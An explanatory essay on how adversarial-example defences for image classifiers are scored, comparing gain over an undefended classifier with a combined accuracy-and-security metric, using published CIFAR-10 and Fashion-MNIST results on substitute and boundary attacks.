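# Scoring adversarial defences: gain over an undefended classifier versus a combined accuracy and security score

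## What is measured when a classifier is defended

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which learn the task from tens of thousands of labelled pictures. They do well on ordinary images but badly on adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an ordinary image with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes the classifier return a wrong label, although a person can still see what the picture shows. A defence is any addition to the classifier, or change in its design or training, meant to make such alterations fail.

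Making a classifier harder to fool often makes it less accurate on pictures nobody has tampered with. Anyone who compares two defences therefore has to decide whether to count that loss in the score, and one overlapping group of researchers has scored defences both with and without it.

### One picture, slightly changed

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They changed a photograph so slightly that the eye cannot see the difference, and GoogLeNet, a network for classifying photographs, changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon". The change was 0.007 on the network's internal scale, which matches the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints this example.

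Their recipe, the fast gradient sign method, reuses the machinery of training. During training, a computer works out how each weight in the network affects the error and adjusts the weights to make the error smaller. The attacker leaves the weights alone, works out how each pixel affects the error, and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction makes the error larger:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

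Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the weights and J the error. One pass through the network is enough.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such a small change can have such a large effect by considering a single linear unit, which multiplies n inputs by n weights and adds up the products. If the average size of a weight is m, changing every input by ε in the harmful direction shifts the total by ε·m·n. For a fixed ε, the shift grows with the number of inputs, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them. The researchers argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. With a much larger ε of 0.25, the method raised a simple classifier's error rate on handwritten digits to 99.9%.

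Evaluations limit how far the altered picture may be from the original. Without a limit, an attacker could paste a truck over a cat, and "truck" would then be the right answer. The studies most relevant here usually cap the change to each pixel value. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2021) uses a cap of 0.05 for one dataset and 0.1 for another, on a scale where the full range of a pixel has length 1. Success rates under different caps are not comparable.

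The two datasets come up again and again:

- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles, 10,000 of them for testing.
- Fashion-MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels in ten classes of clothing, shoes and bags, again with 10,000 for testing.

A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a particular wrong label, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong label will do, so a defence usually scores worse against it.

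### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights, and can compute the gradient in the formula above directly. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights, only some mix of training data and the ability to submit images and read the answers, which is roughly the position of a customer of an online classification service.

Some black-box attacks use queries alone. If the service returns a confidence for every label, the attacker can alter the input a little at a time and estimate the gradient from how the confidences change. If it returns only the winning label, the attacker can search for the boundary where the label changes.

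In practice, a defence that survives white-box attacks may not survive black-box ones, even though a black-box attacker knows less. Some defences leave the classifier about as easy to fool as before but make its gradient useless to an attacker, which is called gradient masking. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, but attacks that don't need it still work. A white-box attacker could run the black-box attack as well, but many evaluations of defences tried only gradient methods or added only a weak black-box attack.

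The black-box attack that matters most for comparing scores uses a substitute, a second network that the attacker trains to imitate the defended one. The attack relies on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool another. Goodfellow and colleagues had already measured transfer on handwritten digits. They trained one network normally and another partly on adversarial examples, as a defence. The normal network misclassified 40.9% of the examples computed on the defended one. The defended network misclassified 19.6% of the examples computed on the normal one, slightly more than the 17.9% it misclassified when attacked directly.

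Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, the earlier version of the same paper, set out the procedure, which they took over from previous work:

1. The attacker sends training images to the defended classifier and writes down the labels that come back. The strongest attacker in their experiments starts with the whole training set.
2. The attacker trains the substitute on those images with those labels.
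3. The attacker makes new images by shifting each pixel of the old ones by 0.1, in the direction that raises the substitute's score for the returned label. The defended classifier labels these too, and the attacker trains the substitute again. There are four rounds.
4. The attacker now has a network whose weights are no secret, and runs an ordinary white-box attack on it.
5. The attacker submits the resulting images to the defended classifier and hopes that they transfer.

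The substitute's architecture can differ from its target's. For example, one substitute had four convolutional layers, while the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier it targeted was a far deeper ResNet56.

An adaptive attack is tailored to a particular defence. In the procedure above, the attacker trains the substitute on labels from the defended classifier, so the substitute learns to imitate that classifier, including its mistakes. In a "pure" black-box attack, the attacker makes no queries and trains on the dataset's original labels, so the adversarial images are the same whatever the defence. In *Beware the Black-Box*, switching from the pure to the adaptive attack on Fashion-MNIST raised the success rate by 20% or more against seven of the nine defences.

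White-box attacks can be adaptive as well, though the work this takes varies a lot. *Besting the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) contrasts two cases from earlier research. Attackers had to write a new objective function to break a defence that detects attacks with a statistical test, but only had to run a standard attack for more iterations to break one built from several deliberately diverse networks. Because of this variation, Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues prefer to compare defences under one black-box attack procedure, with the same assumptions for all.

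### Counting right answers

If a defended classifier correctly labels 80 of 100 test images when nobody is attacking, its clean accuracy, p_d, is 80%. The natural comparison is with the vanilla classifier, which is the same kind of model trained normally, with no defence. If the vanilla classifier labels 90 of the images correctly, its clean accuracy, p, is 90%, and the clean-accuracy drop caused by the defence, γ = p − p_d, is 10 percentage points.

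Now an attacker alters the images, and the classifier mislabels 20 of the 80 it had labelled correctly. The attack success rate, α, is 20 out of 80, or 25%. It excludes the 20 images that the classifier had mislabelled before the attack, because the attack did not cause those errors. Defence accuracy, D, is 1 − α, or 75%.

Accuracy under attack is measured over all 100 original images, including the 20 that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Under attack, the classifier still labels 60 correctly, so its accuracy is p_d × D = 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%. The 20 clean errors count as failures whatever the attacker does to them. That seems fair, since an attacker who wants a wrong answer on those images can leave them alone.

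The 75% and 60% figures describe the same classifier facing the same attack, but reporting only the first can hide large differences between defences. Suppose another defence labels only 40 of 100 clean images correctly, and the attack makes it mislabel 10 of those. Its defence accuracy is also 75%, but its accuracy under attack is 30%.

Papers use "robust accuracy" for two different quantities. In *Besting the Black-Box*, Mahmood and colleagues use it for 1 − α, the defence accuracy. They also point out that α alone gives an incomplete picture, because it covers only the images that the defended classifier labels correctly before the attack. Elsewhere, "robust accuracy" commonly means the share of all test images that the classifier labels correctly under attack. A reader who sees only "75% robust accuracy" has to find the definition to know which is meant.

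If accuracy under attack counts clean errors, it cannot exceed clean accuracy, so a score above clean accuracy shows that those errors were left out. *Beware the Black-Box* must have left them out, because its vanilla CIFAR-10 classifier has a clean accuracy of 92.78% but scores 98.6% under one attack that transferred poorly.

### When the classifier declines to answer

Some defences can output a null label, written ⊥, instead of classifying an input that looks suspicious. A simple method is to return ⊥ when the network's highest confidence falls below a threshold, say 0.7. Another is to run several networks and return ⊥ unless they all agree. Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) tried both methods, alone and in combination, in *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification*.

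Their counting rule depends on whether an attack took place. If the system rejects an attacked image, the defence has succeeded, exactly as if it had returned the correct label. If it rejects a clean image, it has made an error, and clean accuracy falls. The attack success rate then becomes

α = Pr[ label after attack is neither correct nor ⊥ | label before attack was correct ]

In the example above, 45 of the 60 surviving images might get the right label and the other 15 might get ⊥. Defence accuracy would still be 75%.

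Counting a rejection as a success is reasonable where a rejection does little harm, for instance where a person can look at the picture instead. But it also means that a system can score highly on defence accuracy alone while rejecting so many images that few people would want to use it. For example, a system might label only 10 of 100 clean images, all correctly, and reject the other 90. If no attack can make it mislabel those 10, its defence accuracy is 100%, but its accuracy under attack is 10%.

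The null label also hinders the attacker during the substitute procedure. When the defended classifier answers ⊥, Mahmood and colleagues have the attacker discard the image. A substitute that had learned to output ⊥ could lead the attack to images that the defence rejects, and avoiding this would require redesigning the attack. They leave open whether a redesigned attack that used the rejected images would do better. Until such an attack is tested, the high defence accuracies of systems that reject many images deserve some caution, because part of the protection may come from the attacker discarding data that the queries supplied.

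### Two scores

*Beware the Black-Box* scores a defence by its gain over having no defence. The researchers run the same attack on the vanilla classifier, call its defence accuracy V, and subtract:

A = D − V

The buffer zone paper uses a single number, δ, that also charges for lost clean accuracy. Lower is better:

δ = p − p_d × D

Kaleel Mahmood, Phuong Ha Nguyen and Marten van Dijk co-wrote both papers, but *Beware the Black-Box* calls its metric "fundamentally different" from the earlier one, which it describes as balancing clean accuracy and security. The difference matters to someone choosing a defence if the two scores rank the same defences differently.

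## The combined score in the buffer zone studies

Nguyen, Mahmood and colleagues (2019) introduced δ together with a new defence in *BUZZ*, the first version of the buffer zone paper. The defence kept attack success rates below 10% but lowered clean accuracy by 15 to 20 percentage points, and they used δ to argue that this was a good trade. The group kept the score in *Besting the Black-Box*, which appeared online in December 2021 and in a 2022 journal volume. That paper renamed the buffer zones "barrier zones" and changed the defence's name from BUZz to BARZ.

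### A defence that needs agreement

An ordinary classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label, and neighbouring regions touch. An image close to a border needs only a small push to cross it. The buffer zone defence puts a gap between the regions by returning ⊥ unless several networks all agree on the label. The gap is the set of images on which the networks disagree, and an attacker has to push an image all the way across it to change the label. If the gap is wide enough, a person would notice the alteration.

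Networks trained on the same pictures tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them does not widen the gap much. Nguyen and colleagues therefore give every network its own transformation of the input and train it on images transformed that way. For CIFAR-10, they add a fixed pattern of random offsets to about 35% of the pixels, then resize the picture from 32 pixels a side to between 32 and 104. The attacker knows what kind of transformations the designer uses, but not the particular patterns. The attacker can add only one perturbation to the picture, which reaches each network in a different form and has to push all of them to the same wrong label.

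Clean images have to pass the same vote, so if seven of eight networks recognise a cat and one doesn't, the system rejects the picture. Each added network makes this more likely, and the random offsets also destroy some detail. In the 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, the vanilla classifier had a clean accuracy of 88.4%, against 76.0% for the defence with two networks, 68.3% with four and 60.9% with eight. A 2020 revision used a better type of network, and the figures rose to 93%, 85%, 81% and 76%. The researchers also tried scrambling the CIFAR-10 images more thoroughly, but gave this up because clean accuracy fell too far even when the networks were trained on the scrambled images.

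### From four accuracies to δ

There are four situations to consider, because a classifier may or may not have a defence and may or may not be under attack. Here they are with the 2020 figures for BUZz4, the version with four networks:

| | Vanilla classifier | BUZz4 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | p = 93% | p − γ = 81% |
| Attack | 26% | (p − γ)(1 − α) = 70% |

δ is the drop from the top left cell to the bottom right one. The defence first lowers accuracy from p to p − γ. The attack then turns a share α of the remaining correct answers into undetected errors, which leaves (p − γ)(1 − α). So

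δ = p − (p − γ)(1 − α)

and multiplying out the brackets gives

δ = p − (p − γ) + (p − γ)α = γ + (p − γ)α

The term γ is the accuracy lost by using the defence, even if nobody attacks. The other term is the part of the remaining accuracy that is lost to the attacker. For BUZz4, δ is 0.12 + 0.81 × 0.14, or about 0.233, and γ accounts for slightly more than half of that.

The formula does not use the vanilla classifier's accuracy under attack, shown in the bottom left cell. Mahmood and colleagues use it only as a check. If a defence's δ is no lower than the vanilla classifier's, the defence is no better than having none. In their version of the table, this cell is approximately zero because one kind of attack they tried fooled the vanilla classifier every time.

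The formula somewhat understates the performance of a defence that can reject images. Suppose BUZz4 rejects a clean picture and rejects it again after an attacker has altered it. The second rejection is a success under the counting rule for attacked images, but δ counts only images that the defence labelled correctly before the attack, so the picture remains a failure. The quantity (p − γ)(1 − α) is therefore a lower bound on the share of attacked images that the defence handles properly. The gap between this bound and the true share depends on how many of the clean errors are rejections, which the published tables do not separate from wrong labels.

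### Two defences with nearly the same δ

The 2020 figures come from the adaptive substitute attack, in which the attacker has the whole training set and unlimited queries. The researchers tried six ways of making adversarial images from the substitute. The most successful was the momentum iterative method, which takes many small gradient steps and carries some of the direction of earlier steps into each new one. They attacked 1,000 test images that the defence had labelled correctly. They ran the attack on BUZz five times, with new random transformations each time, and reported the worst run for the defender. The runs differed by only about 1%.

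The table also includes a defence called Liu's, after the first author of a study of how adversarial examples transfer between architectures. It consists of two networks with different architectures and does not transform the images.

| System | Clean accuracy | γ | α | Accuracy under attack | δ as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.93 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Liu | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
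| BUZz2 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| BUZz4 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| BUZz8 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.22 |

The inputs are rounded, so they don't always reproduce the last digit. For BUZz2, 0.93 − 0.85 × 0.68 gives 0.35, not 0.36.

Liu's defence and BUZz2 both use two networks and have the same clean accuracy, so comparing them gives a rough idea of what the secret transformations add. The attack success rate is 32% for BUZz2 and 37% for Liu's defence, so the transformations don't add much with two networks. Most of the protection in BUZz comes from using four or eight transformed networks.

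The attack succeeds on 7% of images against BUZz8 and 14% against BUZz4, but their δ values are almost the same, at 0.223 and 0.233 before rounding. Going from four networks to eight raises defence accuracy by 7 percentage points. This applies only to the images that the system labels correctly without an attack, a little under four fifths of the total, so it adds about 5.5 points to accuracy under attack. The 5-point loss in clean accuracy offsets about 4.5 of those points, leaving a net gain of one point.

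A one-point difference is too small to rank two defences, because with 1,000 attacked images the sampling error in each defence accuracy is also about a point. When the group tested the same two designs again for *Besting the Black-Box*, the order reversed, with a δ of 0.212 for four networks and 0.227 for eight.

When two defences have the same δ, Nguyen and colleagues prefer the one with the lower attack success rate in the 2020 supplement, because the adversary has less control over it. In *Besting the Black-Box*, Mahmood and colleagues first allow either a lower attack success rate or a smaller clean-accuracy drop to decide, but then say they choose the defence with the better clean accuracy. These two preferences always favour different defences, because an equal δ means that the products of clean accuracy and defence accuracy are equal, so the defence that is ahead on one must be behind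 on the other. For BUZz4 and BUZz8, the choice still depends on whether the designer cares more about ordinary use or about attacks, which δ was supposed to settle. The 2020 supplement suggests four networks for CIFAR-10, although eight had a slightly better δ there, and leaves the final choice to the user's priorities.

### Eleven defences and fourteen attacks

*Besting the Black-Box* is a much larger comparison. Mahmood and colleagues tested eleven defences, several in more than one configuration, on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. They rebuilt the defences with the same network architecture where they could, so that differences in scores would come from the defence and not the underlying classifier.

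The fourteen main attacks are all untargeted. Twelve use a substitute network and combine six ways of making the adversarial images with an adaptive and a pure version of each. The other two, HopSkipJump and RayS, are boundary attacks, which need only the labels the defence returns. RayS could use up to 10,000 queries per image. Two of the eleven defences have no boundary results because running those attacks on them would have taken weeks.

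For each of the three families of attack (adaptive, pure and boundary), the researchers calculate δ from the attack that does the most damage to the defence, so one defence's δ may come from HopSkipJump and another's from RayS. This rule is sensible because a real attacker would also choose the method that works best. But the main table doesn't always follow it. Its δ values for pure attacks match the detailed results only if the momentum method, often the strongest, is left out. For BARZ-4 on CIFAR-10, the main table has 0.215 and the appendix has 0.251.

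Here are some of the CIFAR-10 results, with D for defence accuracy:

| System | Clean accuracy | D, adaptive | δ, adaptive | D, boundary | δ, boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 92.8% | 25.9% | 0.688 | 0% | 0.928 |
| Vanilla, 99% threshold | 78.8% | 89.2% | 0.225 | 0% | 0.928 |
| Madry | 75.2% | 76.7% | 0.351 | 52% | 0.537 |
| MulDef-8 | 85.6% | 39.7% | 0.588 | 74% | 0.295 |
| BARZ-4 | 81.1% | 88.3% | 0.212 | 16% | 0.798 |
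| BARZ-8 | 75.7% | 92.6% | 0.227 | 39% | 0.633 |
| BARZ-8R6 | 77.7% | 89.8% | 0.230 | 87% | 0.252 |

"Madry" is the adversarial training method from Aleksander Madry's group, which trains a network on correctly labelled adversarial examples. MulDef trains a series of networks on adversarial examples made for earlier ones, and picks one at random to answer each query. For each query, BARZ-8R6 chooses six of its eight networks to vote.

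Under the adaptive attack, BARZ-4 has the best δ and BARZ-8 has the best defence accuracy. BARZ-8 has a worse δ than BARZ-4 because its four extra networks reduce clean accuracy by 5.4 points and raise defence accuracy by only 4.3 points.

The result is similar on Fashion-MNIST under boundary attacks. BARZ-8R2, which picks two of its eight networks for each query, is narrowly ahead of Madry's adversarial training, with a δ of 0.1606 against 0.1623. The difference is equivalent to less than a fifth of a percentage point of accuracy under attack. Adversarial training has the higher defence accuracy, 96% against 90%. The text of the paper gives 92% for BARZ-8R2, but the appendix gives 90%, and the published δ follows from the appendix figure. BARZ-8R2 makes up for this gap with a higher clean accuracy, 86.1% against 80.6%. The two defences are close only under boundary attacks. Under the strongest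 adaptive attack, the defence accuracy of adversarial training falls to 48.9%, compared with 73.0% for BARZ-8R2.

The choice of attack changes the ranking far more than any of this. BARZ-4 has the best δ on CIFAR-10 under adaptive attacks, but boundary attacks succeed on 84% of the images it had classified correctly, and its δ rises to 0.798. The 2020 supplement had recommended this four-network version for CIFAR-10. At that time the group had not run boundary attacks on it and described such attacks as inefficient. BARZ-8R6 chooses networks at random, which helps because the same image can get different answers on different queries, making the border hard to locate.

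The vanilla classifier with a 99% confidence threshold, a still simpler system, is another example. Its δ under adaptive attacks is 0.225, slightly better than that of BARZ-8, which uses eight transformed networks. But HopSkipJump defeats the thresholded classifier completely. A δ value is only as reliable as the attack used to measure α, and the adaptive results alone might have suggested that a confidence threshold was a sufficient defence.

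For the same reason, the good values for BARZ-8R6 may not last. The attacker in these experiments trains one ordinary network as a substitute. Nguyen and colleagues also considered an attacker who imitates the structure of the defence by building a substitute from a small set of representative image transformations. They expected their defence to hold against this attacker but left the question for future work.

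### When the attack is weak

If α is close to zero, the second term in δ = γ + (p − γ)α is also close to zero, so δ is approximately γ. The best defence is then the one that changes the classifier least, which is sometimes no defence at all.

Targeted attacks are a good example because they often fail even against a vanilla classifier. In the 2020 results for CIFAR-10, the strongest targeted attack succeeded on 19% of images against the vanilla classifier and on 3% against BUZz8. But the vanilla classifier has the better δ, 0.18 compared with 0.19 for BUZz8. In the 2019 results, the vanilla classifier also had the best δ for targeted attacks on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

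Nguyen and colleagues explain that a targeted attack already has something like a buffer zone to cross, since the image may have to pass through the regions of other labels before it reaches the chosen one. They therefore advise judging a defence by its δ under the strongest attack, which is an untargeted one. This is reasonable if untargeted errors matter to the system's owner. An owner worried about only one particular mistake, such as a classifier accepting a forged document as genuine, would learn more from the targeted figures.

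Mahmood and colleagues write that the BARZ family has the smallest δ in every attack scenario. Their appendix contains an exception, again for a weak attack. Under pure targeted attacks on Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training with examples made on several other networks has a δ of 0.093, compared with 0.105 for the best BARZ version. The adversarially trained network kept all of the vanilla classifier's clean accuracy.

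### The argument for a single number

Mahmood and colleagues argue that reporting clean accuracy and defence accuracy separately "leads to fuzziness", because nobody knows which matters more or which combination is best. A reader who sees 81% and 88% for one defence and 76% and 93% for another cannot tell which to use from those figures alone, but the combined score δ ranks the two defences.

The 2019 paper gives an example in which the combined score is the right measure. Suppose someone registers an object with an online service by sending n photographs of it, and an attacker can intercept and alter all of them. The service takes a majority vote over the labels. In expectation, (p − δ)n of the photographs are still labelled correctly, and in the worst case all the others carry the label that the attacker wants. The vote is safe only if p − δ is more than 0.5. By the 2020 figures, BUZz4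 passes with 0.70 and Liu's defence just passes with 0.54, while the vanilla classifier fails with 0.26. The calculation is less exact for BUZz, because some of the photographs counted in p − δ come back as ⊥ and contribute no vote. Still, the service depends on how many photographs are labelled correctly when all of them are under attack, so high defence accuracy on a small set of easy images would not help it.

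But the example also shows that δ ranks defences built on the same vanilla classifier only by their accuracy under attack, p_d × D. That accuracy equals p − δ, and p is the same for all of them, so the defence with the lowest δ always has the highest accuracy under attack. Clean accuracy affects δ only because an image that the defence gets wrong without an attack is also counted as wrong under one.

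If p varies, even this ordering can fail. The 2020 supplement lists a δ of 0.211 for an adversarially trained network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where p was 78%. The 2019 value for BUZz with four networks on CIFAR-10 was 0.247, where p was 88.4%. The ImageNet network has the better δ because it had less accuracy to lose, but its accuracy under attack is about 57%, against 64% for BUZz. It was also tested against a weaker attack, which is another reason not to compare the two δ values. Accuracy under attack at least has the same meaning whatever the value of p.

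The more serious limitation is that δ measures performance only for the case where every input is adversarial. Most inputs to most classifiers are ordinary images. BARZ-4 classifies 81.1% of these correctly, BARZ-8 75.7% and the vanilla classifier 92.8%, and δ does not weight these differences separately. Whether a defence is worth having also depends on how often attacks occur.

Mahmood and colleagues recognise this and say that a designer should look at clean accuracy as well as δ. They plot each defence with δ on one axis and clean accuracy on the other, call δ "by no means the definitive" way to understand the trade-off, and print all the separate accuracies in an appendix. These are fair concessions, but they bring back much of the ambiguity. A defence that is better on both axes is better with and without an attack, and the plot makes such cases easy to see. Where one defence has the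 better δ and the other the better clean accuracy, the reader has two numbers and no rule for combining them. For example, under boundary attacks on CIFAR-10, BARZ-8R6 is about 4 points ahead of MulDef-8 in accuracy under attack and about 8 points behind in clean accuracy.

The researchers had a stake in the choice of score because they were proposing a defence with a large γ. Most of the defences they compared it with had been designed to preserve clean accuracy, and BARZ would have lost a comparison that allowed a drop of only a few points. They say openly that their defence aims to minimise δ "despite a possibly significant drop" in clean accuracy. Defence accuracy alone would favour BARZ even more than δ does, because it ignores γ. The paper's abstract uses defence accuracy when it reports more than 85% "robust accuracy" against all the attacks. That figure corresponds to BARZ-8R6, whose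 accuracy under the worst of the fourteen attacks is about 67% on CIFAR-10.

The main result is the same on either measure. Among the defences tested against all fourteen attacks, the best competitor on CIFAR-10 is Madry's adversarial training, with a worst-case defence accuracy of 52% and an accuracy under attack of 39%. BARZ-8R6 scores about 35 points higher on the first measure and 28 points higher on the second.

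In *Beware the Black-Box*, where they did not use δ, Mahmood and colleagues were less enthusiastic about trading clean accuracy for security. They wrote that the improvement from buffer zones "comes at a cost in clean accuracy", and that an ideal defence would not affect clean accuracy much. They thought that combining detection with image transformations might be a useful direction for future black-box defences, provided that someone could reduce the loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

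## Nine defences measured by their gain over no defence

Eight of the nine defences in *Beware the Black-Box* came from other research groups, and most had appeared at leading machine learning conferences. Their designers had focused on white-box attacks and tested black-box attacks little or not at all. Mahmood and colleagues wanted to know how much protection each defence adds when the attacker cannot see inside the classifier. They write that they did not aim to show that any defence was broken, which fits their choice to measure gain over no defence instead of giving each defence a pass or fail.

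### The defences

- BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms) puts each picture through a random sequence of alterations, such as swirling, added noise and JPEG compression. BaRT-4 uses up to four of them.
- ComDefend uses two extra networks to squeeze the picture from 24 bits per pixel to 12 and then reconstruct it before classification.
- The Odds are Odd ("Odds") adds noise to many copies of a picture and tests whether the network's scores shift as they typically do for adversarial examples. If they do, it returns ⊥.
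- Feature Distillation is a form of JPEG compression that removes most detail from the frequencies that matter least to the network.
- BUZz is the buffer zone defence, here with two or eight networks.
- ADP trains three networks together, with an extra training term that pushes their scores for the wrong labels apart.
- The distribution classifier ("DistC") resizes and pads the picture at random many times, then passes the whole spread of the network's outputs to a second, small classifier.
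- ECOC (error-correcting output codes) has several networks produce the bits of a codeword, and the codewords for different classes are far apart.
- k-WTA (k-winner-take-all) replaces the usual activation function inside the network with a discontinuous one, which spoils the gradient for a white-box attacker.

### The attacks

The vanilla classifier is a ResNet56 for CIFAR-10 and a VGG16, an older and simpler design, for Fashion-MNIST. The researchers built the defences on the same two architectures where they could.

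Every attack uses a substitute network, in either the pure or the adaptive version. The adaptive attacker has 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training data. Each substitute is used for twelve attacks, a targeted and an untargeted form of six methods for making adversarial examples. Four methods follow the sign of the gradient: the fast gradient sign method, two versions that repeat it in small steps, and the momentum iterative method (MIM). The other two, C&W and EAD, search for a change just large enough to fool the substitute.

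Mahmood and colleagues left out adversarial training because a designer can add it to almost any defence, making it unclear which part provided the security. They also left out attacks that rely only on queries, arguing that a little randomness stops them. That reason is fair for BaRT, but BUZz uses fixed transformations, and the boundary attacks in *Besting the Black-Box* later did it serious damage. The large gains for BUZz below therefore apply only to substitute attacks.

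### How large a gain is good

The paper calls this score "defense accuracy improvement" and defines it as A = D − V, where D and V are the accuracies of the defended and vanilla classifiers under the same attack. Under any one attack, V is the same for all nine defences, so A ranks them exactly as D does. The sign of A also shows whether a defence helps, since A is negative when the defended classifier is less accurate than the vanilla one.

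Measuring the gain over no defence is useful when an attack is weak, because a defence's accuracy can look excellent on its own even if the defence doesn't help. Against the adaptive C&W attack on CIFAR-10, Feature Distillation has a defence accuracy of 96.6% and the vanilla classifier has 98.6%, so the gain is −2.0 points.

V also limits how large the gain can be, since D cannot exceed 100%. Mahmood and colleagues take this into account in their advice on reading the score:

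| V | Largest possible gain | Their reading |
|---|---|---|
| about 99% | 1 point | A may be zero but should not be negative |
| about 85% | 15 points | 10 points may be good |
| about 40% | 60 points | at least 25 points for an effective defence |

They explain the last line by saying that the attack then fails more than half of the time. But if V is 40%, a gain of just over 10 points is enough for that, and 25 points brings D to 65%. If V is much lower, 25 points is not enough. Under MIM, the vanilla Fashion-MNIST classifier has a V of 11.1%, so the attack still succeeds on nearly two thirds of the images against a defence that gains 25 points.

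In the results, the researchers use 25 points as a general threshold and call any smaller gain "marginal". On CIFAR-10, no defence could reach that threshold against eight of the twelve adaptive attacks by the attacker with all the training data, because the undefended classifier's score, V, is already above 75%, which leaves less than 25 points to gain. The threshold is meaningful only for the other four, which are the untargeted gradient-sign attacks.

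### Seven of nine fall short

Untargeted MIM is the most effective attack on the vanilla classifier on both datasets, so it leaves defences the most room for improvement. The table shows each defence's gain against this attack when the adaptive attacker has all the training data, along with the drop in clean accuracy, γ, both in percentage points. For BaRT, it uses the version with the largest gain on each dataset, BaRT-4 on CIFAR-10 and BaRT-6 on Fashion-MNIST.

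| Defence | γ, CIFAR-10 | A, CIFAR-10 | γ, Fashion-MNIST | A, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUZz-8 | 17.1 | 66.7 | 15.8 | 80.9 |
| BUZz-2 | 7.7 | 49.3 | 8.2 | 62.0 |
| Odds | 21.4 | 31.9 | 18.1 | 2.4 |
| BaRT | 17.7 | 18.4 | 15.4 | 30.6 |
| Feature Distillation | 21.5 | 13.8 | 8.2 | −4.3 |
| ComDefend | 4.3 | 8.4 | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| DistC | 9.6 | −1.0 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| ECOC | 3.7 | −3.0 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
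| ADP | −1.5 | −11.2 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| k-WTA | 5.3 | −12.4 | 0.5 | −4.8 |

The paper's main finding is that seven of the nine defences gain less than 25 points on each dataset, whichever of the twelve attacks the full-strength attacker uses. The exceptions are BUZz and Odds on CIFAR-10, and BUZz and BaRT on Fashion-MNIST. Odds gains almost nothing on Fashion-MNIST.

Any threshold between about 24 and 31 points would give the same seven defences on each dataset as the 25-point convention. Among the defences that fall short, the largest gain under any of these attacks is 20.3 points on CIFAR-10 (BaRT) and 23.3 on Fashion-MNIST (ECOC), while the weakest defence to pass gains 31.9. The finding is less secure for other attackers. When the attacker has 75% of the training data, the targeted MIM attack on Fashion-MNIST leaves ECOC with a gain of 27.5 points, which is above the 25-point threshold.

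A defence can also "pass" while its absolute security is low. BaRT-6 gains 30.6 points on Fashion-MNIST, but its defence accuracy is 41.7%, so the attack still succeeds more often than it fails.

With about 1,000 attacked images per system, sampling error alone makes a gain uncertain by nearly four points either way. The small negative gains for DistC and ECOC on CIFAR-10 are therefore compatible with no effect. The losses of more than ten points for ADP and k-WTA are too large to be explained by sampling error, although each result still depends on the particular substitute model that was trained.

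Mahmood and colleagues plausibly explain several of the results near zero. DistC leaves the vanilla network's convolutional layers almost unchanged and retrains only what comes after the output, so examples that fool one network tend to fool the other. k-WTA disrupts the defended network's gradient, but an attacker with a substitute network doesn't need it. The defences that pass either reject suspicious inputs or transform pictures so heavily that the designer has to retrain the network on transformed data, and BUZz does both. Heavier transformation doesn't always help further, since BaRT-8 does no better than BaRT-6 on Fashion-MNIST.

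### The gain can rise while the defence gets worse

The experiments with different amounts of training data show how strongly A depends on the attacker. These are the results for untargeted MIM on CIFAR-10:

| Attacker's share of training data | V | D, BUZz-8 | A, BUZz-8 | D, BaRT-10 | A, BaRT-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 99.3% | 20.0 | 46.8% | −32.5 |
| 25% | 59.7% | 97.1% | 37.4 | 38.9% | −20.8 |
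| 50% | 42.6% | 94.7% | 52.1 | 41.8% | −0.8 |
| 75% | 39.2% | 94.2% | 55.0 | 39.1% | −0.1 |
| 100% | 25.9% | 92.6% | 66.7 | 38.2% | 12.3 |

As the attacker gets more data, BUZz-8 becomes easier to fool, yet its gain more than triples because the vanilla classifier deteriorates much faster. The effect is even clearer for BaRT-10, whose defence accuracy stays around 40% throughout while its gain goes from a serious loss to a modest improvement. Against an attacker with 500 pictures, a user would be much safer without BaRT-10, which someone who saw only the last row might not realise.

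The pattern is different on Fashion-MNIST, where V falls from 47.5% to 13.5% as the attacker's share of the data rises from 1% to 25%, and changes little after that. A reported gain therefore needs to come with V and a description of the attack. The paper averages gains over attackers, giving Odds an average of 19.3 points on CIFAR-10, but this combines attacks that leave very different amounts of room for improvement.

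Dividing the gain by its ceiling removes some of this dependence:

A / (1 − V) = 1 − (1 − D) / (1 − V)

This is the proportion of successful attacks that the defence prevents. For BUZz-8 it falls, as expected, from 97% against the weakest attacker to 90% against the strongest. This measure has a weakness too, because when V is near 99% the denominator is based on only about ten images out of a thousand. Mahmood and colleagues report the plain difference.

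### Whether the vanilla classifier is the right baseline

The strongest reason for using A is that it isolates what the defence adds. If someone tests a defence on a better network than its rivals, D includes the network's advantage, while A removes it as long as the vanilla classifier has the same network. The two networks don't always match closely, and the comparison is less reliable when they don't.

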